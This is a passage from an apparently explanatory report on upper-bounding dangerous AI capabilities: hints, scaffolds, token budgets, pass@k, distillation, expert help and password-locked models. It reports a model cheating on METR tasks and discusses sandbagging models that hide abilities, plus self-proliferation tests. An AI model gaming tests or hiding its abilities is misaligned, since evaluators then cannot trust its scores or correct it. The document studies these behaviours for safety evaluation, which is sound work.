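A tester can also vary the amount of help. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which the goal is to break into a system and retrieve a secret string. Each task is divided into a series of questions, such as which file contains the weakness, and the answer to the last question is the secret string. In the guided condition, the agent works through the questions in order. Only the last question counts toward its guided score, so that score can be compared with the score of an agent that had no guidance.

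With guidance, scores rose for GPT-4o (from 12.5% to 17.5%) and Llama 3.1 405B (from 7.5% to 15.0%), but fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 17.5% to 15.0%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 7.5% to 5.0%). Each model attempted each of the 40 tasks once, so a single task is worth 2.5 points and most of these differences could be chance. The action limits also differed, with 15 actions for a whole task without guidance and five for each question with it.

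Guidance had a clearer effect on the difficulty of the tasks the models could solve. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, three attempts and a more flexible command line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken just over two hours. These models are from 2024 and much weaker than current ones, but the comparison shows that guidance can reveal when a model is closer to solving a difficult task than its unaided score suggests.

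Cybench guides the model with questions about what to look for, but the model must still find the answers, so this guidance is not a perfect oracle. OpenAI also used hints when it tested gpt-oss on a simulated network. To get an upper bound, a tester could give the model the correct answers to all the earlier questions and leave only the last step. If the model still fails, a retrofit that improves only the earlier steps will not be enough. If it succeeds, the tester can remove answers one at a time to find which ones the model needs.

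### A written description in place of a picture

For a model without vision, the obvious oracle is a person who describes the picture. Unlike most oracle tests, this one measures something users can do on the day of release, so the score is a lower bound on what the text-only model can do with a helpful user. It may not be an upper bound on what a vision retrofit could do, because the description may leave out details the task requires.

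With documents, the tester can supply the same text that a search tool would return. A written description is a less exact substitute for a picture. It is easy to write that a chart's labels overlap, but hard to convey the exact shape of a curve, a slight difference in shade or the positions of fifty small objects. A vision adapter gives the language model hundreds of vectors for a single picture, and some of them may carry details that a tester would not think to write down.

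What people write down also depends on what they know. Someone who doesn't understand the task may leave out the one detail that matters. An expert will notice it, but may also write "the sample is contaminated" where a novice would write "there are grey spots near the edge". The expert's version includes a diagnosis, so the test partly measures the expert's help. For an upper bound, giving the model too much help is a safer mistake than leaving out a detail it needs.

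The tester can check whether the descriptions are complete by giving them to experts who haven't seen the pictures. Suppose experts answer 90 of 100 questions correctly with the pictures and 70 with only the descriptions, and the model answers 60 correctly from the descriptions. At least 20 questions depend on something the descriptions left out, so the model's score of 60 is not an upper bound. A cautious tester would assume that a retrofitted model might correctly answer every question that experts could answer only with the pictures, which could raise the bound to 80 or more.

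A fixed description has the same weakness as a fixed set of files. With a vision retrofit, a user can photograph the result of each step and ask what to do next, and the model can ask for a closer view. To cover this, the tester can let the model question the person who has the picture, and can supply a new description after every step. The person should answer only what the model asks, and the tester should record the answers so others can judge how much of the success came from the model.

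## Tests that spend more on scaffolds, sampling and fine-tuning

An oracle test perfects one step of a task and leaves the model to do the rest. A developer can instead try to improve performance on the whole task by giving the released model more attempts, more tokens, a better scaffold or extra training, then measure how far the score rises. The final score might be an upper bound if the developer puts in more effort than any outsider will, but outsiders can also use methods that appear after the release. In at least one case, such methods improved performance more than the developer could have before the release.

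### Measuring a gain in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a hacking test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such gains to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If an enhancement raises a model trained with compute C to a score that an unenhanced model would need training compute C′ to reach, the gain is C′/C.

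One example uses school mathematics problems. GPT-3 generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a second copy of the model, trained as a verifier to score solutions, selected the one with the highest score. With this verifier, a version with 6 billion parameters did better than a fine-tuned version with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but producing each answer then took about 200 times as much compute.

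Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' published experiments. Most of the enhancements were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, applies the same measure to long step-by-step reasoning. It estimates that the gain of early reasoning models on three tests of science and mathematics was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute.

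A developer that expects retrofits to be worth a 26-fold increase in training compute could try to use this as a proxy, by testing a sibling model trained with more than 26 times the compute. However, the factor depends heavily on the task. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained a factor of more than 20 on factual and arithmetic questions but nothing significant on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The measure is also meaningless for tasks that no amount of training would let a model do without tools. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to say how gains combine, although they expect diminishing returns. Their estimates are good evidence that a cheap addition can help as much as using a much larger model, but are too rough to set a bound.

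### What $36 of computing added to a hacking agent

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured what an attacker with very little money could add. They put an open model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in an existing scaffold and gave it puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. It solved 58% of them in a single attempt. They then allowed five kinds of improvement:

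- more attempts at each task;
- more steps within an attempt;
- a new prompt after each failure, which the model wrote itself;
- training the model on its own successful attempts;
- letting the model redesign its scaffold.

The attacker in this experiment had no stronger model to copy from and no human help. Eight hours on an H100 chip, costing less than $36, raised the success rate by more than 40% of its starting value, to above 80%. The test had only 36 puzzles, so each counts for almost three percentage points, but the gain is too large for a few lucky solves to explain.

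Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best, ahead of simply trying again. Training helped even though the model had only 33 successful attempts to learn from. But longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so it could do worse when it had many tries. A developer therefore can't measure the gains from training and repeated sampling separately and add them up.

Most of the improvement depends on being able to retry. An attacker with a copy of a program can attack it any number of times, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. An attacker who gets only one try can still make a longer attempt or prepare for it, and Wei and colleagues found that preparation took much more computing. They recommend assessing the two situations separately.

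The result is a lower bound on what outsiders could do with this model, because the budget was tiny and the rules excluded outside help. A claim about what outsiders could do with $100,000 would have to cover far more.

### Attempts, votes and choices

When a model makes several attempts at a task, testers can score them in different ways. The most generous is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a tester has n attempts, of which c are right, the estimate is

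pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 12 attempts and 3 right, pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%.

In majority voting, the system submits the most common answer. In best-of-k, it submits the answer that some selector, such as a verifier, rates highest. These methods can give very different results, as in this invented example with ten attempts at each of two questions:

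| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong answers | 5 the same, 2 others | 7, all different |
| pass@10 | Solved | Solved |
| Majority voting | Wrong | Right |
| Best-of-10 | Right if the selector recognises a right answer | Right if the selector recognises a right answer |

With more attempts, pass@k approaches 100% on both questions, but majority voting becomes less likely to solve question A because the shared wrong answer more reliably gets the most votes.

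On a given set of attempts, pass@k can't be lower than the other scores, because voting and selection can only submit an answer from one of the attempts. It is therefore an upper bound for every way of choosing among those attempts, including verifiers that nobody has trained yet. But it does not cover methods that change the attempts themselves, such as the rewritten prompts in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

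Besides choosing among answers, a verifier can also tell the model whether each one is right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit several answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and counted a success if any answer was right. The extra submissions added 9 points without feedback and 25 when the model learned whether each answer was right. Knowing that an answer was wrong apparently helped the model keep searching.

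Whether pass@k is realistic depends on the field. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, so one success in many attempts is enough. A laboratory worker may need weeks and materials to check each suggestion, so their results would be closer to best-of-k with an unreliable selector. A low success rate per attempt is therefore much less reassuring in hacking than in laboratory work. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. At that rate, 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

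### Larger token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, at AISI, also measured what happens when a model can work for longer. Their scaffold replaced older parts of the model's input with a summary when the input became too long, so an attempt could continue past the context window. These are the average gains for six models, comparing the usual budget for each test (or the top of its range) with a much larger one:

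| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The gains on the last two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. All ten models tested on AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens.

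Other AISI work also finds the largest effects in hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost $10 on average, which an ordinary criminal could easily afford. Models released before November 2025 gained much less from the extra tokens.

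AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The tokens needed grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated corporate network takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On this and another simulated network, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

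METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got a different result with software tasks. When it raised the budget of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). This fits the small gain on SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget was already 16 million. At lower budgets, AISI did measure a gain in software scores, of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Software scores may level off at a smaller budget than hacking scores.

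METR researcher joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* that METR is unsure where the limits are for the largest projects, and that large projects which divide into parts seem to benefit most. Adamczewski, Owen and Rein allow 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding whole programs. FrontierMath's original scaffold allowed 100,000 tokens, so a budget that looked reasonable a few years ago can now be far too small.

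### Specialised and default scaffolds

Developers have put a lot of work into scaffolds for their own models, but in METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not clearly outperform general-purpose scaffolds. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's default scaffold in 14.5% for GPT-5. METR points out that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, while its tests run without human input.

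Other comparisons find large differences. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap was wider for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). Top scaffolds often had prompts written for this benchmark, with separate stages for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Such tailoring is reasonable in an upper-bound test because someone who wants to attack one kind of target would build a scaffold for that target too.

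Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison of three scaffolds, using five models on general research tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points between scaffolds, excluding runs affected by a software fault, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. Some of the 28 points may come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold used the web differently. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which probably made scaffolds with a planning stage more useful.

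Opus gained more from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks than the weaker Claude models did, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. The best scaffold also differed between models. A design with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles helped the Claude models on these tasks but not Gemini or GPT-5.5. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, and GPT-5 did better with a more elaborate scaffold.

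A competent default scaffold may therefore match a commercial product but still fall far short of a scaffold built for a particular kind of task. A developer looking for an upper bound should tune several scaffolds to each dangerous task and keep the highest score.

### How to read a curve of score against effort

Testers can plot a model's score against the number of tokens, attempts or training examples. If the curve is still rising at the end, the last score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the final doubling of the budget. They divide the points gained by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, to get the gain per tenfold increase, and treat a gain below one point as a plateau. A model that scores 50.0 at 5 million tokens and 50.2 at 10 million has a slope of about 0.7, which counts as a plateau.

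A plateau applies only to the method that produced the curve. Scores can level off because of a step or time limit, or because the model keeps repeating the same command. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, but letting the models revise and resubmit answers raised their success by 14 points on a pass-or-fail version of the score. If the test had accepted only one answer, scores would probably have levelled off lower, however many tokens it allowed.

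The level at which a model's performance plateaus also matters. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Mythos Preview both stopped improving within the tested range. Mythos Preview was completing most of the steps, but Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at an early stage, where a better method might have helped it a great deal.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that scores eventually plateau. Returns diminish even where AISI finds no plateau, because with a constant gain per doubling, each gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. A developer that has stated its budget can use this trend to estimate what a larger budget would add. If a model gains five points per doubling and the trend continues, an attacker with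 eight times the tester's budget would gain about 15 more points, which the developer can add to its score.

An attacker can also spend a whole budget on one target, while testers have to spread theirs over many tasks. Running 71 hacking puzzles five times each at $10 an attempt costs about $3,550. An attacker with $100,000 could make 10,000 such attempts on a single system. A developer can't spend that much on every task, but it can spend heavily on a few of the hardest.

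### Reasoning copied from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. It also published older models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families that it had retrofitted by training them on R1's worked answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the 32B Qwen version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o, a leading closed model of 2024, scored below 22.3% on AIME 2024.

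*Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compares the models before and after distillation on a broad set of practical tasks:

| Change after distillation | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | +1.63% | +2.65% |
| Logical reasoning | +9.50% | +19.92% |

The overall gain is small partly because several of the models got worse at other tasks, such as understanding or writing text. A developer that tracked only the average would have missed a large improvement in reasoning, the ability most relevant to planning an attack or working out why an experiment failed.

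Scores on tests like AIME are also noisy. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran the distilled 32B model on AIME 2024 many times and got scores from 60% to 80%, averaging about 71%. The quality of the retrofit matters even more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), DeepSeek's 7B Qwen retrofit scored 52.3% on the same competition, while Bespoke Labs' fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 20.3%. Testing only the weaker retrofit would have badly understated what outsiders could do.

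No scaffold test at the time of release could have covered these retrofits, which trained the models on R1's answers. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September, before R1 existed. Each company could only have given its model more attempts, a better scaffold or training on the model's own successful answers. A very large pass@k test might have revealed part of the gain, on problems that the models already solved occasionally.

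Heavy fine-tuning without a teacher would also have set the bound too low. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same 32B base model, the result performed about as well as Alibaba's early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, but significantly worse than the distilled version on every benchmark. DeepSeek had more experience with this kind of training than almost anyone at the time, so Alibaba had little reason to expect a better result before release. Alibaba's finished QwQ-32B later scored 2.56% higher than the distilled model on the practical tasks.

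To cover distillation, a developer could use the expected score of the best teacher model that outsiders will have by the end of the period, assuming that students rarely beat their teachers. Davidson and colleagues point out that distillation can't improve the very best model because it needs a stronger teacher. But even the best open models trail the closed ones, so stronger teachers are almost certain to appear over a year. Their scores may well be above the threshold, which makes this a demanding proxy.

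### How long the bound lasts

A generous scaffold test gives an upper bound for weaker versions of the methods it includes, such as those with fewer attempts, a smaller token budget or a less reliable verifier. With a safety margin, it may also cover modest improvements to those methods. It doesn't cover retrofits that add a new kind of input or train the model to imitate a teacher model that doesn't exist yet.

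Even without new methods, the bound weakens as tokens get cheaper. If the price falls tenfold within the stated period, the same money buys ten times as many tokens, which is just over three doublings. At five points per doubling, that adds about 17 points. The developer should test with the number of tokens that the attacker's money will buy at the end of the period.

Past cases suggest that such a bound stays valid for a few months. The distilled models appeared about four months after Qwen2.5 and six months after Llama 3.1. Scaffolds improve quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, model scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. AISI had estimated that, with a small token budget, the best models' time horizon in hacking doubled every 4.7 months. With 50 million tokens, the recent trend is about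 60% steeper, which would make the doubling time about three months. These figures describe new models, but such models also serve as teachers for the next retrofits.

It therefore seems reasonable to repeat the tests every three or four months, or sooner if a much stronger teacher model or a new training method appears. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, already allows for more frequent tests, or a lower alert level, when progress makes its safety buffer look too small. The tasks also need replacing, because AISI found that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, recent models succeeded so often on its shorter hacking tasks that it could no longer calculate a time horizon.

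After an open release, a developer can use further test results only to warn defenders and inform the decision on the next model. If it wants a scaffold test to cover twelve months, then before publishing the weights it has to allow for the improvements that three or four later rounds of testing would have found.

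## Tests in which experts help the model

When a model fails a task, giving it a larger budget often doesn't reveal what the model lacked. An expert who watches the attempt may be able to supply what was missing by choosing the best of the model's ideas, repairing a broken tool or writing worked examples for the model to train on. A developer can use this help as a proxy for what a retrofit might add.

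### Counting expert help in bits

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a way to measure such help in 2024. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain how it works. The testers divide a task into milestones and start the model at each one as if it had completed those before. If the model can't get past a milestone, an expert steps in. At every step, the model writes several possible next actions, and the testers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. Picking number i on the list counts as

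log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.

The formula gives option i a prior probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), and these probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list. The first option takes 1 bit to specify, the second about 2.6, the third about 3.6 and the sixteenth about 8.1.

Suppose a task takes four steps and the expert picks options 1, 1, 3 and 2. The expert's help totals 1 + 1 + 3.6 + 2.6, or about 8.2 bits. To estimate the model's chance of succeeding alone, the testers multiply the prior probabilities: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/288.

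If the model still fails with this help, a person writes out a solution and the testers measure the probability the model assigns to it. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from Google DeepMind, describes combining these measurements into a total number of bits. The total was meant to track progress on tasks that models still fail and to predict when they will succeed, not to bound what a retrofit could do.

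Google has reported this count for an open-weight model. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives results on ten tasks related to self-proliferation, an agent's ability to copy itself to other machines and acquire the resources to keep running:

| Model | Tasks completed alone | Milestones passed | Expert bits for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
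| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

An ordinary test would have scored all three models zero. Bits and milestones rank the models in the same order but give different distances between them. Gemma 2 is two-thirds of the way from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro by milestones, but less than a third of the way by bits.

The totals also make little sense as probabilities. Gemma 2 needed about 1,250 bits per task, which would mean about a 1 in 10³⁷⁵ chance of success. This is partly because a person's written solution is only one of a huge number that would work.

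### Why the bit count underestimates ability

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten easier tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times without help to find the actual success rate, and compared it with the estimates from milestones and from expert help. These are five of the ten tasks:

| Task | Actual success | Milestone estimate | Upper limit from milestones | Estimate from expert bits |
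|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Run a series of scripts | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| Calculate amounts of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |

The estimate from expert bits was too low on all ten tasks. The doubling task shows why. It has eight milestones, and even if the expert accepts the model's first option at each one, the help still counts as eight bits. That gives an estimated success rate of 1/256, or 0.4%, but the model almost always completes the task.

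Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can convert bits into reliable probabilities. A tester could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a message, until it needed as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would then have the same bit count but very different success rates. A better measure might be the share of options that would make progress. If 15 of 16 options would, the tester would multiply the estimate by 15/16 instead of 1/2. But the expert would have to judge every option.

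The upper limits from milestones were too low on seven of the ten tasks, although a limit at this level of confidence should be too low only about once in forty times. The models had often reached the right answer without passing every milestone in the expected order. When Højmark and colleagues counted only runs that passed them all in order, nine of the ten actual success rates fell within the intervals. Retrofits could make this problem worse, because a new tool may let a model reach the goal in ways that nobody considered when setting the milestones.

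A developer looking for an upper bound would do better to ignore the conversion and record only whether the model completes the task with the expert's help. The expert then acts as a very good selector at each step, so a failure is evidence that better selection alone would not be enough. The expert should pick the best option instead of the first promising one, and the list of options should be long. If the model writes a useful action once in 100 attempts, a list of 16 options has only a 15% chance of including one.

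### Extending the estimate to many attempts

The estimates above are for a single attempt, but anyone with the weights can try repeatedly. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what a record of failures implies about a long series of attempts. They reanalyse one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which required the model to implement a research paper in four milestones. Two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues had reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance of completing the task in one trial.

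A model that fails forty times may still have some ability. If its success rate were 8.8% at every milestone, the chance of forty failures in a row would be 0.912⁴⁰, or about 2.5%. At that rate, the chance of passing all four milestones in succession would be about 0.006%.

The risk over many attempts depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record supports the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the model has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts at single milestones. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

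This difference matters for retrofits because a scaffold that saves progress could move a model from the first situation to the second. If a developer had tested with full restarts, a fairly simple change to the scaffold could push the model past the developer's bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the model can't skip milestones or find another route, and that it does no better in real use than from the states the testers prepared. Their method uses milestone tests more carefully, but it doesn't remove the problem that Højmark and colleagues found.

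### Repairing spurious failures

An expert can also review failed runs and ask whether a small fix would have changed the result. Guidelines by METR (2024) divide failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works for almost any task. Examples are refusals, formatting errors, a crashed tool, or a model that gives up with plenty of its token budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a technical concept.
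- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that might cause problems on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

A failure caused by the model's habits counts as spurious only if an attentive person could notice and correct it without special knowledge of the field. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model might repeatedly assume that tasks are easier than they are.

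In METR's procedure, evaluators first improve the model and its scaffold on a set of practice tasks until they have fixed the spurious failures and dealt with at least the five most important causes of failure. They then run the real test. If a spurious failure appears, they can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They still count real failures as failures.

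These options can give very different scores. Suppose a model passes 12 of 40 tasks and fails 28, with 14 spurious failures, 4 tradeoffs and 10 real failures. If the evaluators rerun the 14 tasks with fixes and the model passes 5, its score rises from 30% to 42.5%. If they instead count all 14 as successes, it rises to 65%. Counting the 4 tradeoffs as well raises it to 75%, which would put the model over a threshold of 70%.

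To set an upper bound on the abilities retrofits might add, the developer should count tradeoffs as successes, because someone planning misuse may need the model for only one kind of task. Counting spurious failures as successes is also safer than patching one error in each run, because a run that ends early may hide other errors.

Retrofits can also fix real failures, which is the harder problem. METR's examples include not knowing enough about a technical subject and having difficulty using information from earlier in the input. A search tool could supply the knowledge, and a context extension could help with long inputs. METR set out to measure what moderate effort could draw out of a model, so it makes sense to leave these failures in place for that purpose. But a developer that expects new tools or training should not treat the repaired score as an upper bound.

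METR also described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", because it had not yet done a full evaluation this way. In the overview of its autonomy evaluations, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, although finding and fixing failures during the test would still take a lot of labour.

### Two METR evaluations

METR's tests of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini show how hard it can be to finish repairing a model's failures. Neither model outperformed the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities. Small changes to the scaffold had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended.

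In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon, here the length of task it completes half the time, depended heavily on how METR scored those runs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a horizon of 11.3 hours when METR counted them as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable.

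Neither figure gives a developer the information they would need about a retrofit, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. The best solution would be to remove the shortcut and run those tasks again. Until then, a cautious developer would have to accept that the test provides no useful upper bound, because the higher figure is unreliable and the lower one may be far too low.

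### Training on expert demonstrations

Experts can also write correct answers for the developer to train the model on, as they did for OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. To measure how well this draws out an ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

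Most of the locked models had 7 billion parameters. For writing code, solving mathematics problems and explaining mistakes in code, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that a full written solution contains much more information than a single-letter answer.

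With enough good demonstrations, the models came close to their performance with the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code. They fell short on that task, probably because they had originally learned it through reinforcement learning, which had worked better than imitating the demonstrations.

Poor demonstrations were a more serious problem. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their full ability, even with more answers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to draw out abilities related to hacking and weapons. A developer would face the same problem if its experts were less capable than the model at some part of the task.

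The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and they trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes. It worked poorly for mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because it then almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

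Training on demonstrations from one locked area of mathematics recovered performance in the others, often even when each area had a different password. But training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective. A developer that suspects a model has a hidden dangerous ability therefore can't rely on harmless demonstrations from an unrelated field.

### *The Elicitation Game* and harder locks

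*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models with hidden abilities, including some that also had circuit breaking, the defence that scrambles a model's internal processing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the findings: prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and steering, which adds a fixed change to a model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

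Le and colleagues then found a form of steering that works on many of these models. They compared the model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it hides its ability, and found the direction in which the two differ. Two to five pairs of examples were enough for this. They then set the activity in that direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount.

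On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94–101% of the accuracy lost without the password, about the same as fine-tuning. On models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% for one version of Mistral 7B, 94% for another and only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. Adding random noise to the weights failed on all eleven models that Le and colleagues had locked themselves, so a negative result from a noise test is not good evidence that a model has no hidden abilities.

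The new method also failed on models with circuit breaking, which disrupted the activity again after each correction. A developer that used only this method could mistake a successful defence for a lack of ability. Fine-tuning remains a sensible first choice. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as strong and the most widely adopted method. But as with scaffolds, a developer looking for an upper bound should try several methods and keep the highest score.

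### Recovering an ability and teaching a new one

Password-locked models are a favourable case for demonstrations because researchers had already trained them to use the ability whenever the password appeared, so a few examples could restore it. In a small experiment with artificial tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models needed two to four times as many examples if they had been locked from the start of training.

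A model that has never learned something may need far more training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not catch up even after training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but together they suggest that success with a few demonstrations is very weak evidence of how much training a new ability would take.

Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that fine-tuning to recover hidden abilities doesn't help estimate what tools, scaffolds or very large training runs could add. If a model failed to improve after 500 expert demonstrations, that would therefore be some evidence that it had no easily recovered ability, but weak evidence about what it could learn from 500,000.

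Password-locked models are still useful for checking the testers, and METR suggests including one in an evaluation as an adversarial check. Suppose a locked model scores 80% with the password and 20% without it, and a team that doesn't know the password raises the score to 65%, recovering 45 of the 60 hidden points, or three-quarters. If the team then fails to improve the model being evaluated, the developer has some idea of how much the team might have missed. The estimate applies only to abilities hidden in a similar way.

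### When expert help exceeds a retrofit

Expert help makes a proxy more conservative when it includes something no plausible retrofit could supply, such as a virologist's ability to spot subtle mistakes. If the model still fails with that help, its failure is better evidence of a wide margin than a failure with an ordinary search tool would be.

Testers have to limit the expert's help, because an expert who could do anything might complete the task without the model. Those limits determine which retrofits the test covers. If the expert can only choose among the model's actions, the test misses actions that the model never writes but that a stronger teacher model could train it to write. Letting the expert answer questions covers more retrofits, but only if the model asks the right questions.

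Experts also work slowly. Højmark and colleagues allowed 30 messages per run and showed the expert 16 options for each, so a full run could require reading 480 options. At 30 seconds per option, that would take four hours. At the same rate, a task with 1,000 steps would take more than 130 hours. A scaffold, by contrast, could run many copies of the model at once. Expert help is therefore a poor substitute for a retrofit whose main advantage is speed or the number of attempts, as in many kinds of hacking.

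The time experts spend matters even when the task is short. In the Google DeepMind talk, the speaker says a few weeks of deliberate elicitation improved results by roughly another 30%, and the talk gives no reason to think the improvement had ended. Outsiders would have more time than that and could use later methods.
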